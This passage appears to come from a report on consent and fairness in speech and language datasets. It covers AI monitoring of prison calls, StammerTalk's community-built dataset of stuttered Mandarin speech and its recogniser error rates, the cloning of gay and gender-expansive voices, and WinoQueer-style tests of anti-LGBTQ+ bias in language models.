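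The Howard recordings could be used to train a speech recogniser or a synthetic voice, since audio with accurate transcripts can train either. People who wanted their phones to understand them did not necessarily want to help build a machine that sounds like them. Howard could ask contributors about each use separately.

### Prison calls as training data

A prison telephone company has little reason to hold community events, because it records calls automatically. Securus Technologies, one of two companies that together control more than 80% of the American prison communications market, began building AI tools from its recorded calls in 2023. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* (December 2025) summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and in 2025 it was piloting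 a broader model at places it refused to name. The tools scan phone and video calls, texts and emails for signs of planned crimes, such as smuggling, and pass what they find to human agents.

Securus did not train its models specifically on AAE. But about a third of the people in American prisons are Black, compared with about 14% of the population, so Black prisoners and their families supply a large share of prison calls. Recognition errors accidentally give them some privacy, and better recognition can make them easier to monitor. If an officer searches transcripts for a three-word phrase, and the software has a 35% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, it transcribes the whole phrase correctly about 27% of the time. With a 10% chance of error per word, the figure is 73%.

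These errors are poor protection, though, because they can also attribute to people things they never said. An officer who sees an alarming sentence in a transcript may start an investigation before anyone listens to the recording. Cunningham and colleagues warn that misrecognition in policing can threaten people's safety. A Black caller therefore has reason to fear both an inaccurate system and an accurate one, and more training data would fix only the inaccuracy.

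The callers had very little opportunity to consent. Securus Technologies has published the recorded notice it uses in New York City jails. Incarcerated callers hear that "An inmate's use of institutional telephones constitutes consent" and that police may receive their calls. The person who answers hears only that the call may be recorded or monitored. The notice does not mention training AI. Someone who objects can hang up, but may then lose the only practical way to talk to a parent or child.

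Wong (2026), in *Private Equity Backed Prison Technology Is Monetizing Children's Data*, calls such consent coercive, especially as prisons cut back on in-person visits. Children under 13 also use these services. Wong argues that a federal law on children's online privacy requires verifiable parental permission, and that a recorded warning does not meet this requirement. The companies reply that they do not aim their services at children. No court or regulator has yet adopted Wong's position, but the argument is strongest for children, who cannot sensibly agree to have their speech used as training data just by talking on a call.

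Securus defends the monitoring as crime prevention. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the company could point a language model at "an entire treasure trove" of data and detect crimes while people were still thinking about committing them. Securus has said that people consent to recording if they stay on the line after the notice. It said this after wrongly recording calls in New York that should have been private, about half of them to lawyers' numbers, because of what it called a clerical error. Even if a court accepts that staying on the line is consent to recording for security, the caller has not necessarily agreed to help build a commercial product.

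The Thomson Reuters Foundation has reported that American courts have given prisons wide scope to monitor calls for safety. Smuggling and threats do happen, so a prison has a reasonable case for searching a few suspects' calls. But training a model also requires everyone else's calls. Bianca Tylek, director of the prison rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus charges prisoners for calls while collecting their data, and pays them nothing for it.

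Other companies sell similar tools. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that LEO Technologies had used Amazon's transcription service to flag keywords in prison calls, and that large telephone providers now include AI monitoring by default. In July 2026 LEO launched a product that recognises speakers by voice, whatever name or number they use. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, compares the company's promise that qualified staff will review every finding with its offer, on the product page, to let customers upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. A relative who answers one call from prison could then be identified in every later call they take part in.

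Howard can refuse to give its recordings to a company like Securus or LEO, and there is no evidence that either has them. It has less control over what the recordings help to build. Google sells speech recognition through its cloud service. If Google uses the Howard data to improve that product, a monitoring company could buy the improved version without applying to Howard. Only a condition in Google's licence could prevent this, and Google would have to impose it on its customers.

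Prisoners and their families may end up paying for the surveillance. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to raise its limits on the price of prison calls, from 6 to 11 cents a minute in state prisons, and to let companies recover the security costs of recording and monitoring. By February 2026 Securus was satisfied enough with the new limits to seek to drop its lawsuit over the old ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* (2026).

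## Stuttered speech: people who stutter collect their own data

In December 2022, the organisers of StammerTalk, a volunteer community of Chinese speakers who stutter, decided to build a dataset of their members' speech. They recruited the speakers, held the conversations and wrote the rules for transcribing them. AImpower.org, an American non-profit, helped them. One of its researchers, Shaomei Wu, stutters and already knew the organisers. StammerTalk had much more control over its data than prisoners and their families, who cannot choose whether a telephone company trains software on their calls.

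About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound or a word, stretch a sound, or get stuck in a silence that speech therapists call a block. Speech recognisers make three to four times as many errors on stuttered speech as on other speech, according to earlier research cited in *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024). Voice assistants also often cut in during a block, because the part that decides when someone has finished speaking was trained on the pauses of fluent speakers.

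### What was wrong with the earlier recordings

Researchers already had some recordings of stuttering, mostly in English. FluencyBank, made for training speech therapists, had 3.5 transcribed hours from 32 adults. UCLASS, a British collection, had less than one transcribed hour, from 25 children. SEP-28k was larger, with 23 hours of podcasts by people who stutter, but it consisted of three-second clips with labels for the stutters and no transcripts. LibriStutter had 20 transcribed hours, but these were audiobooks read by fluent speakers, with repetitions and stretched sounds inserted by software. Companies held much more data but seldom shared it. Google, for example, had over 1,400 hours of speech by people with various impairments.

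Most of these collections also lacked ordinary conversation. Stuttering depends on who is listening, and most people who stutter do not stutter when they are alone. So a volunteer who reads sentences to a laptop, as in Common Voice, may sound far more fluent than the same person on the phone to a bank.

### Seventy conversations between people who stutter

StammerTalk started as a podcast in 2020 and has hundreds of members on the messaging service WeChat. It has no budget, no paid staff and no legal status in any country. Two of its organisers, Rong Gong and Lezhi Wang, who both stutter, did all the interviewing during 2023, on evenings and weekends (Li and Wu, 2024, *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*). Gong worked for a speech technology company in Austria, and Wang was a data scientist in the United States.

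They met each of the 70 participants by video call for about an hour. After a short introduction, they talked for half an hour about the participant's life and experience of stuttering. The participant then read out 200 voice commands, such as requests to play a song or navigate to a shop. Each participant received 100 yuan (about $14), some of it Gong's own money. Anyone who considered themselves a person who stutters could take part without a test. This included people who hide their stutter by swapping difficult words for easier ones. A company might have turned them away as too fluent.

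Li and Wu surveyed the first 58 participants, and 55 replied. Forty-nine ranked the project's value among their most important reasons for joining, and 43 ranked the chance to talk to someone from StammerTalk that highly. Only 19 ranked the money among their most important reasons, while 29 ranked it among the least important. Gong recalled people saying "oh, you also stutter!" and then saying they could relax.

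Wang wanted to "publicize my stutter" and put the project on her CV, partly because this would make it easier to tell colleagues and employers that she stutters, and partly because she saw her knowledge of the community as a professional advantage. Some participants also valued being able to speak without hiding their stutter, as many people in China do because of the strong stigma. But people who want to stutter openly in front of others may not want strangers to download the recording, and Wang herself opposed releasing the audio.

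The friendly atmosphere put people at ease, which made them stutter less, so the interviewers sometimes asked participants to stutter on purpose. Wang also asked very relaxed people harder questions to make them feel as if they were at a job interview. Of 49 participants who answered a question about difficulties, 17 said that stuttering deliberately was hard. Some stutters in the dataset are therefore imitations, though the people who produced them know what a real stutter feels like.

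Women made up 34% of the participants, compared with 20% or less of adults who stutter. Few older people took part (48 of the 55 survey respondents were under 35), which is also a weakness of Swivuriso's South African recordings.

### Why the reported sizes differ

StammerTalk's organisers sometimes speak of 70 hours, roughly the length of 70 one-hour sessions. The annotated speech totals 48.8 hours, which Li and Wu round to 50. It comes from 72 speakers, including the two interviewers, Gong and Wang. The 70 participants averaged 33 minutes each, or 38.5 hours in total, so about ten hours presumably come from the interviewers. A recogniser trained on all the annotated speech would be trained on far more from those two than from any other speaker.

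*AS-70* (Gong, Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the 48.8-hour version to speech researchers. Xue, Gong and colleagues (2024), who call it open-source, divided it up again for the StutteringSpeech Challenge, a competition in which teams built software to detect stutters or recognise the words.

A smaller version on Hugging Face has 43 hours of speech from 66 speakers, including the two interviewers and 64 of the participants. StammerTalk says it left out the other six because participants had not all received and given the same consents. Anyone with an account can download this version after sharing contact details and accepting the conditions. This is much easier than getting access through Howard University, where somebody decides on each application.

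### Error rates with and without the repetitions

Li and Wu used the recordings to test two free recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper (large-v3) and a Mandarin version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0. They measured the character error rate because written Chinese does not separate words with spaces. They called a stutter mild if it affected up to 5% of what a person said, moderate up to 20%, and severe above that.

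They scored each recogniser twice, first against a cleaned transcript that left out repeated words and fillers such as "um", and then against a verbatim transcript that kept them.

| Speech and transcript | Whisper: mild | Whisper: moderate | Whisper: severe | wav2vec: mild | wav2vec: moderate | wav2vec: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, cleaned | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
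| Conversation, verbatim | 12.5% | 17.4% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| Commands, cleaned | 23.0% | 28.4% | 66.5% | 28.6% | 38.2% | 59.5% |
| Commands, verbatim | 23.3% | 30.8% | 59.3% | 27.9% | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Errors rise with the severity of stuttering in every row. Li and Wu write that Whisper's error rates in conversation are well above those for the general population, but this is less clear for mild stuttering. Whisper gets 10.7% of characters wrong in that group's conversations, which is between its error rates of 7.7% and 12.8% on two public Mandarin tests. The figures for severe stuttering come from only seven people in conversation and four reading commands.

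Whisper made more errors on commands than on conversation, although people stuttered less when reading commands. Li and Wu suspect that Whisper relies on context to predict a plausible sentence, and a five-character command offers little. Errors on commands are a problem for people who stutter and want to use a voice assistant.

The choice of transcript also changes how the recognisers compare. On severely stuttered conversation, Whisper makes fewer than half as many errors as wav2vec when both are scored against the cleaned transcript, but they are level when scored against the verbatim one. Whisper tends to drop repeated words, and its omissions rise from 7.9% to 24.2% when repetitions count as part of the speech. wav2vec transcribes more of the sounds but often writes the wrong character for a sound it has recognised correctly.

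### What fine-tuning achieved

Gong and colleagues tested an older version of Whisper (large-v2) and found character error rates of 14.5% for mild stuttering, 28.5% for moderate and 95.3% for severe. They defined the severity groups differently from Li and Wu, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Whisper may also have recognised more of the severely stuttered speech than the 95.3% suggests. A repeated syllable can send the model into a loop in which it writes the same character hundreds of times, and each one counts as an added error, so a few such failures can dominate an average. In an example from StammerTalk's *AS-70* web page, someone asks for a song in five characters and Whisper's error rate is 4,420%.

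Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper and two other models, Conformer and HuBERT, on part of the recordings. All three improved. Conformer performed best, possibly because it had already been trained on a large amount of transcribed Mandarin, while Whisper still had trouble with severe stuttering. In StammerTalk's examples, errors in the looping song request fell to two characters out of five. HuBERT's errors on the four-character command "turn off voice" fell from four to none, and Conformer's error rate on a sentence from a conversation fell from 50% to 20%. These examples were selected, so they are a better guide to the kind of improvement than to its size.

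The gains on commands are probably larger than they would be in daily use. Participants read from prepared lists, so the same command could appear in both the training and test data, spoken by different people. The results on conversation are a fairer guide because no conversation was repeated. Jingjin Li, Qisheng Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Our Collective Voices*, later also fine-tuned recognisers on the dataset and report that this helps reduce the recognisers' bias towards fluent speech.

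### Whose speech counts as correct

If a man says "my my my name is Ming" and the software writes "my name is Ming", the output has no errors when scored against a cleaned transcript, but a 33% error rate against a verbatim one, because two of the six words are missing. The score depends on whether the person writing the reference transcript treats the repetitions as part of the man's speech or as a fault for the software to remove. The same choice arises in African American English when a recogniser adds "are" to "They almost alike".

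StammerTalk chose to keep the repetitions in its transcripts. A Chinese speech-data company transcribed the recordings for free, but its annotators did not stutter and had never done this kind of work. Gong wrote guidelines for them, then corrected their work over three practice rounds. The transcripts mark five kinds of stutter, so a researcher can keep the repetitions or remove them automatically. Li and Wu argue that transcribing speech verbatim is more accurate and treats stuttering as a normal way to talk.

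But Gong and colleagues removed the stuttered characters from the transcripts before their own recognition experiments. A model fine-tuned on such text learns to leave the stutter out. Gong had led the collection and insisted on verbatim transcription, so outsiders did not impose the removal on the community. A cleaned transcript is reasonable for a command, such as a request to play a song, because the speaker mainly wants it carried out. The verbatim version remains available to anyone who wants to train a recogniser that writes down exactly what people say.

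### Labels made by people who stutter

Stutters are hard to label consistently. The original SEP-28k annotators were not clinicians and apparently did not stutter. Their agreement was 0.62 for repeated words, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for stretched sounds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, used some SEP-28k clips to test Whisper in English and found that it did worst on repeated sounds. Charan Sridhar, who stutters, listened to 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them.

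In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) counted 939 cases in which the original annotators had marked a type of stutter that Sridhar did not hear, and 352 in which they had missed one that he heard. Many of the extra labels were ordinary hesitations, such as a long "um" from someone thinking about an answer. A detector trained on them would learn to find stuttering in fluent people. Sridhar's labels are one person's judgement, but he had mostly chosen clips on which the original annotators agreed, so the labels in the rest of the dataset may well be worse.

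Tang and colleagues then wrote new guidelines for English with Sridhar, Gong and two speech therapists, one of whom stutters. In one recording, a speaker seemed to repeat "how" and stretch its first sound. Sridhar called it a block, comparing it to bumping repeatedly into a jammed door. He and Gong also listened for strained breathing and small noises from the teeth or vocal cords, which annotators often overlook. The software splits a recording wherever an automatic transcript shows words, so an annotator who plays only those pieces may miss these sounds, or a silent block, between them.

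People with personal experience of stuttering still disagreed. Sridhar treated breathing as a useful sign, but Jia, the therapist who stutters, worried that it would complicate the work because people also use breathing to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that avoiding a stutter might itself be part of stuttering. The group therefore preferred to let each reviewer revise the previous reviewer's work rather than take the usual majority vote.

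Four people who had contributed recordings then checked the labels on their own speech. Two noticed small stutters that the annotators had missed. Another, Tatianna, could see why an annotator had marked repetitions, but knew that her blocks sound like that. Tang and colleagues also asked what kind of transcript they wanted. For text messages and smart speakers they mostly wanted the words alone, but some wanted the stutter to show when they were dealing with strangers. Tatianna remembered a job interviewer who had mistaken her stutter for incompetence, and wished she had had a record of it to argue her case.

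The study is exploratory, with eight participants, and does not establish that such labels make a recogniser more accurate. It does suggest a simple design in which the software keeps both versions and the speaker chooses between them.

### What people who stutter want done with their speech

In *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group about the use of such data. They interviewed eight advocates and researchers, six of whom stutter, then surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. They recruited through stuttering organisations, so people who avoid the subject altogether are probably missing from the sample.

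On a scale from 1 to 5, both groups gave average scores above 4.3 to using their speech for academic research, better technology, the training of speech therapists and public campaigns about stuttering. They differed most on commercial products, which scored 4.3 in China and 3.2 in the United States. Yet both groups were reluctant to give their recordings to companies, and preferred universities and stuttering charities. The Chinese respondents apparently did not mind companies using their speech in products as long as somebody else kept the recordings.

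Respondents were moderately to highly worried about all three dangers the survey listed. Harmful AI-generated content, which could include voice cloning, scored highest, at 3.95 in China and 3.65 in the United States. The other two were technology that discriminates against people who stutter, such as hiring software that marks them down, and leaks of private information.

Respondents wanted someone to check who was asking for the data and why. They also wanted regular updates, a way to ask questions and an easy way to delete their recordings. Updates mattered more to the Chinese respondents. In both countries, payment was the least important reason to contribute, but that doesn't justify leaving contributors unpaid.

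The interviews show how hard this is for volunteers. An organiser of the Library of Disfluent Voices, an open collection of recordings by people who stutter, needed a release form quickly and took most of it from ChatGPT. He realised only later that a technology company might want the recordings for something else. A professor who helps run an established database had more control, with a university's support and password-protected files. She refused an artist who wanted recordings for an installation, because the speakers had not given them for that purpose, and she deleted one person's data on request years after the recording.

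### Recruiting through therapists in Ghana

StammerTalk's approach suits people who can organise online and talk for an hour, but a pilot in Ghana had to reach people who might find either difficult. Isaac Wiafe and colleagues at the University of Ghana, working with University College London, recorded people with impaired speech who speak Akan, the country's most widely spoken language. Their speech was affected by stammering, cerebral palsy, cleft palate or stroke. Participants described pictures in their own words, which gives more natural speech than reading aloud and does not require them to read.

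The researchers found participants through speech therapists and local organisations. This was probably the only practical way, since people with four different conditions have no single community with its own podcast and chat group. Therapists are also used to understanding speech that strangers cannot follow. But a patient may find it awkward to refuse a therapist, and a participant who arrives through a clinic has less say over the design than a member of the group running the project. The Ghanaian collection also sorts its speakers by medical condition, whereas StammerTalk let people define themselves as stutterers.

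The Ghana team published its data, along with a guide for groups that want to collect data in their own language. StammerTalk's success would be harder to copy, because it depended on a member who was a speech engineer and was willing to spend his or her evenings on the project for a year.

### After the files were released

Because the community led the collection, the recordings include people with hidden stutters and half an hour of real conversation from each speaker, and the transcripts are verbatim. StammerTalk had much less power over what happened after the collection than over the collection itself.

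Privacy law was a problem from the start. An organisation is normally responsible for personal data under privacy rules, but StammerTalk is not a legal entity, so a few volunteers had to become the official data controllers. This put them at personal risk if something went wrong. The participants also lived under different privacy laws from the organisers, and two people who led the collection told Li, Liu and colleagues that it took nearly a year to settle how to share the data with researchers outside China.

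The organisers also disagreed about release. Participants had consented to non-commercial use, and Gong wanted to publish the recordings on those terms. Wang was concerned about the legal and privacy risks and wanted to publish only analyses and trained models. The recordings were published. The organisers had edited out personal details and encouraged people to use false names, but Li and Wu doubt that this makes anyone anonymous. The way a person stutters can identify them, and disguising it would ruin the data. Many participants also told intimate stories about their lives. A colleague who recognised a participant's voice would learn that the participant stutters, which they may have spent years hiding.

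The promise of non-commercial use also makes it harder to improve voice products, which is why participants joined, because companies make nearly all of those products. A company that respects the terms can test its recogniser against the published results but cannot train a product on the recordings. Violations would be hard to detect, as with Te Hiku's licence. Since the Chinese survey respondents were fairly open to commercial products, StammerTalk could ask its participants for separate consent to commercial use.

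Other researchers have already used AS-70 in a way that participants in 2023 probably did not have in mind. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) describes how they fed the dataset to two speech generators, CosyVoice2 and MaskGCT, and used the synthetic stuttering to train recognisers, including several from Chinese companies. The participants supported the aim of this work, and nothing suggests that anyone misused their voices. But both generators can imitate a speaker from a short sample, and survey respondents feared harmful synthetic content most. If a participant now changes her mind, StammerTalk can remove her from the Hugging Face version, but it cannot retrieve the copies that competing teams and other researchers already have, or the synthetic speech they have made from her recordings.

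## Queer voices: when a better imitation may be the harm

Voice cloning, which worried many of the people who stutter in the survey by Li and colleagues, is also a medical aid. People who are about to lose their speech, for example to motor neurone disease, can record themselves so that software can later speak for them in their own voice. Apple and Microsoft say they can clone many kinds of voice from a short recording. Sigurgeirsson and Ungless (2024), in *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should*, tested a typical cloning program on gay men whose voices sound gay to other people. The clones sounded less gay than the men did. Even so, the researchers, both gay men, hesitated to recommend fixing this, at least in publicly available programs, and advised against publicly releasing labelled recordings of queer voices.

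"Gay voice" here means a way of speaking that listeners associate with gay men. Earlier research links it to a wide pitch range and to "s" sounds that are long or unusually crisp, but no single feature is always present. Many gay men do not talk this way, and some straight men do.

### How software copies a voice

A cloning program first learns to speak from a large collection of transcribed recordings. XTTS-v2, the free program in the 2024 study, learned from more than 16,000 hours of speech by many people. In training, it learns which sounds go with which text and how voices differ. To copy a new person, it takes a short recording and reduces it to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, similar to those that speaker-recognition software compares. It then reads out any text the user types, using the embedding to guide how the speech sounds. Researchers call this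 "zero-shot" cloning because the program needs no further training on the new speaker.

An embedding cannot hold everything about a voice, and the program can only produce the kinds of speech it has learned. Sigurgeirsson and Ungless expected men with gay voice to be so outnumbered in the training data that the program would reproduce their speech poorly.

### The listening test

The researchers knew of no collection of recordings suitable for voice synthesis and labelled by sexuality, so they chose speakers from an archive of TED talks. Both researchers had to agree that a man had gay voice, and they then confirmed that he was publicly gay or in a public relationship with a man. For comparison, they picked men of similar age who did not sound gay to them and did not publicly identify as gay. The speakers were 20 white and four Black Americans aged 29 to 58. After thirteen listeners rated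 them in a first round, the researchers dropped five speakers from each group because their ratings were not clear-cut.

In the main test, LGBTQ+ listeners from Britain and the United States rated clips from 1 ("definitely sounds straight") to 7 ("definitely sounds gay"). They heard the speakers at each stage of the process, so the researchers could see where any change occurred.

| Clip | Speakers with gay voice | Comparison speakers |
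|---|---|---|
| 30-second extract | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Short clip | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Short clip after noise removal | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Clone saying the same words | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Cutting the talks into short clips and cleaning up the sound made little difference. Cloning narrowed the gap between the groups from 3.2 points to 1.4, because the gay speakers' ratings fell and the others' rose. Sigurgeirsson and Ungless suggest that the others' ratings may have risen because cloning programs usually learn from people reading aloud. In an earlier study, straight men sounded gayer to listeners when they read certain kinds of text than when they talked freely.

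The gay men's clones still scored above the middle of the scale, so the program weakened gay voice without removing it. The test cannot show that a lack of gay speakers in the training data caused the weakening. The clones sounded less natural than the recordings in both groups, and a program that makes every voice less distinctive would push all the ratings towards the middle.

A second experiment tested whether the loss made the men harder to recognise. Listeners heard a real extract, then rated how similar three clips were to it, one from the speaker's clone and two from other people. They matched the clones to the right man about equally often for both groups of speakers. For the gay speakers, but not the comparison speakers, listeners did worse on the clones that had lost more gay voice. (The paper gives the correlation for the gay speakers as −3.44, which is impossible, so it is presumably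 −0.344.)

### What the user of a cloned voice loses

A person who can speak may use a voice clone for a joke or a voicemail greeting, but someone who depends on one uses it to argue with a doctor, flirt and talk to their children. If the clone sounds straighter than they did, they come across as slightly different in every conversation, and they cannot correct it by talking differently. Some people have also worked to develop the voice they would lose, including one of the two researchers, a trans man who had tried to acquire gay voice.

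Cloning may also remove other vocal qualities that people want to keep. Testosterone can give a trans man's voice a constricted sound that speech researchers call "entrapment", and Sigurgeirsson and Ungless worry that noise-removal software could treat this sound as a fault in the recording. The tool they used did not change gay voice, but others they tried and rejected seemed to. They call it discrimination when a program clones some people's voices badly because they are gay.

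### The risks of the obvious repair

The obvious fix is to record many more gay men and label them as such, but voices are recognisable, so a leak would reveal the speakers' sexuality without their agreement. In some countries this could get them killed. Researchers could limit themselves to men who are already publicly gay, as this study did by using TED speakers, but such men are few and unusually prominent, so they don't represent gay men in general.

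The finished program would have its own risks. TikTok encourages users to play with synthetic voices and reuse each other's audio, and Sigurgeirsson and Ungless imagine users choosing a convincing gay voice to narrate someone being weak, promiscuous or bad at sport. Someone could also use the same recordings to train a "gaydar", software that claims to detect gay people. Such software might identify people whom an attentive listener would miss, because bisexual men's speech may have features that listeners do not associate with bisexuality, and few people outside the trans community know the typical qualities of trans men's voices.

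Sigurgeirsson and Ungless therefore advise against releasing labelled queer voices and against building queer voices into programs open to the general public. They also withheld details of how the embeddings of their two groups differed because these could help someone build a detector, although researchers in the field normally publish as much as they can. Their advice does not rule out a private tool that copies one consenting person's voice well.

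### Newer programs and unlabelled speech

Two years later, in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six voice-cloning programs on "gender-expansive" speakers, people who say they do not identify with the sex recorded at their birth. Each program received about ten seconds of speech per person. Sixteen listeners then rated, from 0 to 100, how closely the clones resembled the original voices.

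Three programs copied the gender-expansive speakers better than the comparison group. The best, F5-TTS, averaged 75 for the gender-expansive speakers and 68 for the others. Two programs did worse with the gender-expansive speakers. One was XTTS, the program family from the 2024 study, which averaged 43 for them and 55 for the others. The sixth showed no reliable difference between the groups. The listeners heard only four speakers from each group, so one or two unusual voices could have moved the averages. They also judged overall resemblance and did not say whether a clone had lost anything queer about the voice.

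Francis and colleagues suspect that the training data explains why some programs did better than others. The two that did worse were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and another of the better programs were trained on spontaneous speech gathered "in the wild". Nobody had labelled those speakers as queer, but such a large mixture probably included many queer people. If this is right, developers can make more faithful clones without a register of queer voices. But the people in the recordings had no more say than the Māori speakers whose audio went into Whisper.

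Declining to build a gay voice dataset no longer does much to prevent mockery, because anyone can download several voice-cloning programs and copy a stranger's voice from ten seconds of a video. It still makes it harder to build software that guesses whether a speaker is gay, since such software has to learn from labelled examples. Companies also sell ready-made synthetic characters. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) found that sexualised voices from one such company, ElevenLabs, appeared to rely on dated stereotypes and to ignore the growing presence of queer and trans people in the media.

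Developers may not notice when their programs fail queer speakers, because they often use software to evaluate the results. For XTTS, listeners rated the gender-expansive clones 12 points lower, but none of three programs that measure similarity scored them lower, and one scored them slightly higher. A tool that predicts how good speech will sound to people gave lower scores to the gender-expansive clones from all six programs, including the three that listeners thought had copied gender-expansive voices better. Francis and colleagues attribute this to a probable lack of queer and trans voices in the data behind the measuring tools. They also cite research in which speaker-verification software failed to recognise trans people after they had changed their voices, which could make it harder for them to use a bank that checks callers by voice.

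### Queer people in web text

Language models learn about queer people from whatever text is in their training data, and some of the relevant words are rare there. Non-binary people, who do not identify as exclusively male or female, may use "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". In 2021 Sunipa Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in English Wikipedia and found "he" millions of times and "xe" only a few thousand. A model also splits rare words into fragments, which makes it harder to learn that "xe" behaves like "she". "They" is common, but it usually refers to several people, so a model has fewer chances to learn it as one person's pronoun.

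Queer topics appear far more often than these pronouns, but frequently in pornography, abuse and political argument. Developers try to filter out the worst pages, for instance by deleting any page that contains a word on a blocklist. Those words also appear in health advice and in conversations between queer people, some of whom use old insults as friendly terms. Francis and colleagues note that one large text collection lost a disproportionate amount of queer and trans writing to such filtering, and that this left people who are not queer or trans to define what it means to be queer.

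### Asking people which stereotypes hurt them

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) built *WinoQueer*, a test for anti-LGBTQ+ bias in language models, by asking queer people what had harmed them. They recruited 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, online groups and social media. The respondents described stereotypes about their gender, their sexuality or LGBTQ+ people in general that had caused them harm ranging from distress to violence or job loss. The team read every answer and condensed the most common stereotypes into 182 short phrases.

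They combined these phrases with 11 sentence patterns, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and nine identities, such as lesbian and asexual. Each sentence then got a twin with a straight or cisgender identity in place of the queer one. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The full test has 45,540 pairs. For each sentence S, the software asks how likely the model finds the words that the two versions share:

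score(S) = Σ log P(shared word | context)

The context is the rest of the sentence for models like BERT, which fill in gaps, but only the preceding words for models that write from left to right, as chatbots do. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype scores higher when it is about queer people. A score of 50 means the model has no overall preference.

Twenty models averaged 66.5, so they rated the queer version of an insult as more likely about twice as often as the straight one. Felkner and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of 16 of the models, one on about 119,000 American news articles on LGBTQ+ issues and the other on 4.3 million tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. The average fell to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an early version of the project, had predicted that text by queer people about themselves would work better than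 mainstream news about them.

The result supports that prediction, though less clearly than the averages suggest. The team found the tweets mainly through hashtags about anti-trans bills and events such as Lesbian Visibility Day, so it could not be sure that queer people had written all of them. Half the models fine-tuned on tweets scored below 50, meaning they now preferred the insults about straight and cisgender people. The average looks perfect partly because scores below 50 offset scores above it. Fine-tuning also helped less with stereotypes about non-binary and asexual people than with those about LGBTQ+ people as a whole.

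The two halves of the project also differ in consent. Survey respondents read a form and knew that short excerpts from their answers would become public. Like the writers in the African American English collection, the people who wrote the tweets had accepted only Twitter's terms, and many were protesting laws that targeted them.

### Dutch and German versions

Later researchers have applied the method to other languages. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated the phrases into Dutch and asked 43 queer Dutch speakers whether they recognised them. The respondents confirmed 145 of 171 and added 22 new ones, such as having blue hair or constantly changing pronouns. Thirteen models averaged 50.5, close to an unbiased score, but the average was 79 for non-binary people, 74 for transgender people and 37 for gay men. Beuk and Spanakis suggest that "non-binary" may often appear in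 stereotyped contexts on the web, while "gay" may often appear in neutral ones.

The German study shows why translating an English test is not enough. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, translated the test and also collected 430 experiences from 103 queer German speakers. Eight models averaged 49.3 on the translated sentences and 56.3 on sentences based on those experiences. For non-binary people, the score was higher on the translated sentences (68.7) than on the new ones (35.7), so the choice of sentences can reverse a finding.

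Morch and Braun also fine-tuned the models on queer-friendly posts from the social network Mastodon and newspaper articles on queer subjects. The average score fell by about ten points on the German sentences but by only 1.3 on the translated ones, where one model's score rose by 17. Morch and Braun had far less text than the American team, which may explain part of these mixed results.

Even the meaning of the score can cause confusion. *PRIDE* (2025), which uses WinoQueer to test a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation, says a score above 50 means the model prefers the sentence with the straight or cisgender term, the reverse of the original definition. The models in the English, Dutch and German tests are also small by 2026 standards, and a model's preference between two given sentences does not show what a chatbot would tell a teenager who asks about being trans. These tests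 are most useful for finding stereotypes that outsiders would not have thought to look for.

### A label can out the person who gives it

Beuk and Spanakis asked their respondents about their queer identities but not about age, home region or anything else. Combining such details might make someone easy to find, for example a bisexual woman of 62 from a small town. Because of this caution, they could not check whether their 43 respondents resembled the wider Dutch queer community.

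In speech collections, even an ordinary question about gender can be risky. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues point out in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) that a cisgender man who ticks "male" reveals little, but someone who ticks "non-binary" has come out to whoever holds the file. The label may also go out of date, because people's identities change and hormones or coaching can change their voices. Sheppard and colleagues want contributors to be able to withdraw or update what they gave. They also cite interviews in which trans and non-binary users of Siri and Alexa said they deeply distrusted AI developers and disliked the thought of being visible to them. StammerTalk's organisers published their recordings partly so that people who stutter would be heard, but queer contributors may have more to fear from being heard by strangers.

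A contributor also has to trust whoever may be in power later. In July 2025, six months after Donald Trump returned to office, the US Justice Department announced it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics providing gender-related medical treatment to minors. The subpoena to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia demanded the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of patients who had received puberty blockers or hormones. The department said it was investigating possible fraud and the unlawful promotion of drugs. In September 2025 a federal judge blocked the subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, concluding that its real purpose was to intimidate the hospital into stopping the treatment.

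The doctors had made these records lawfully to care for their patients, just as the Dutch clerks had made their population cards for ordinary administration. The hospital's lawyers defended the Boston patients, and a judge agreed with them. A volunteer with a folder of labelled recordings would probably not have the money or time to fight such a case. A promise of confidentiality on a consent form is therefore weaker protection than never recording the label.

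### What European law allows

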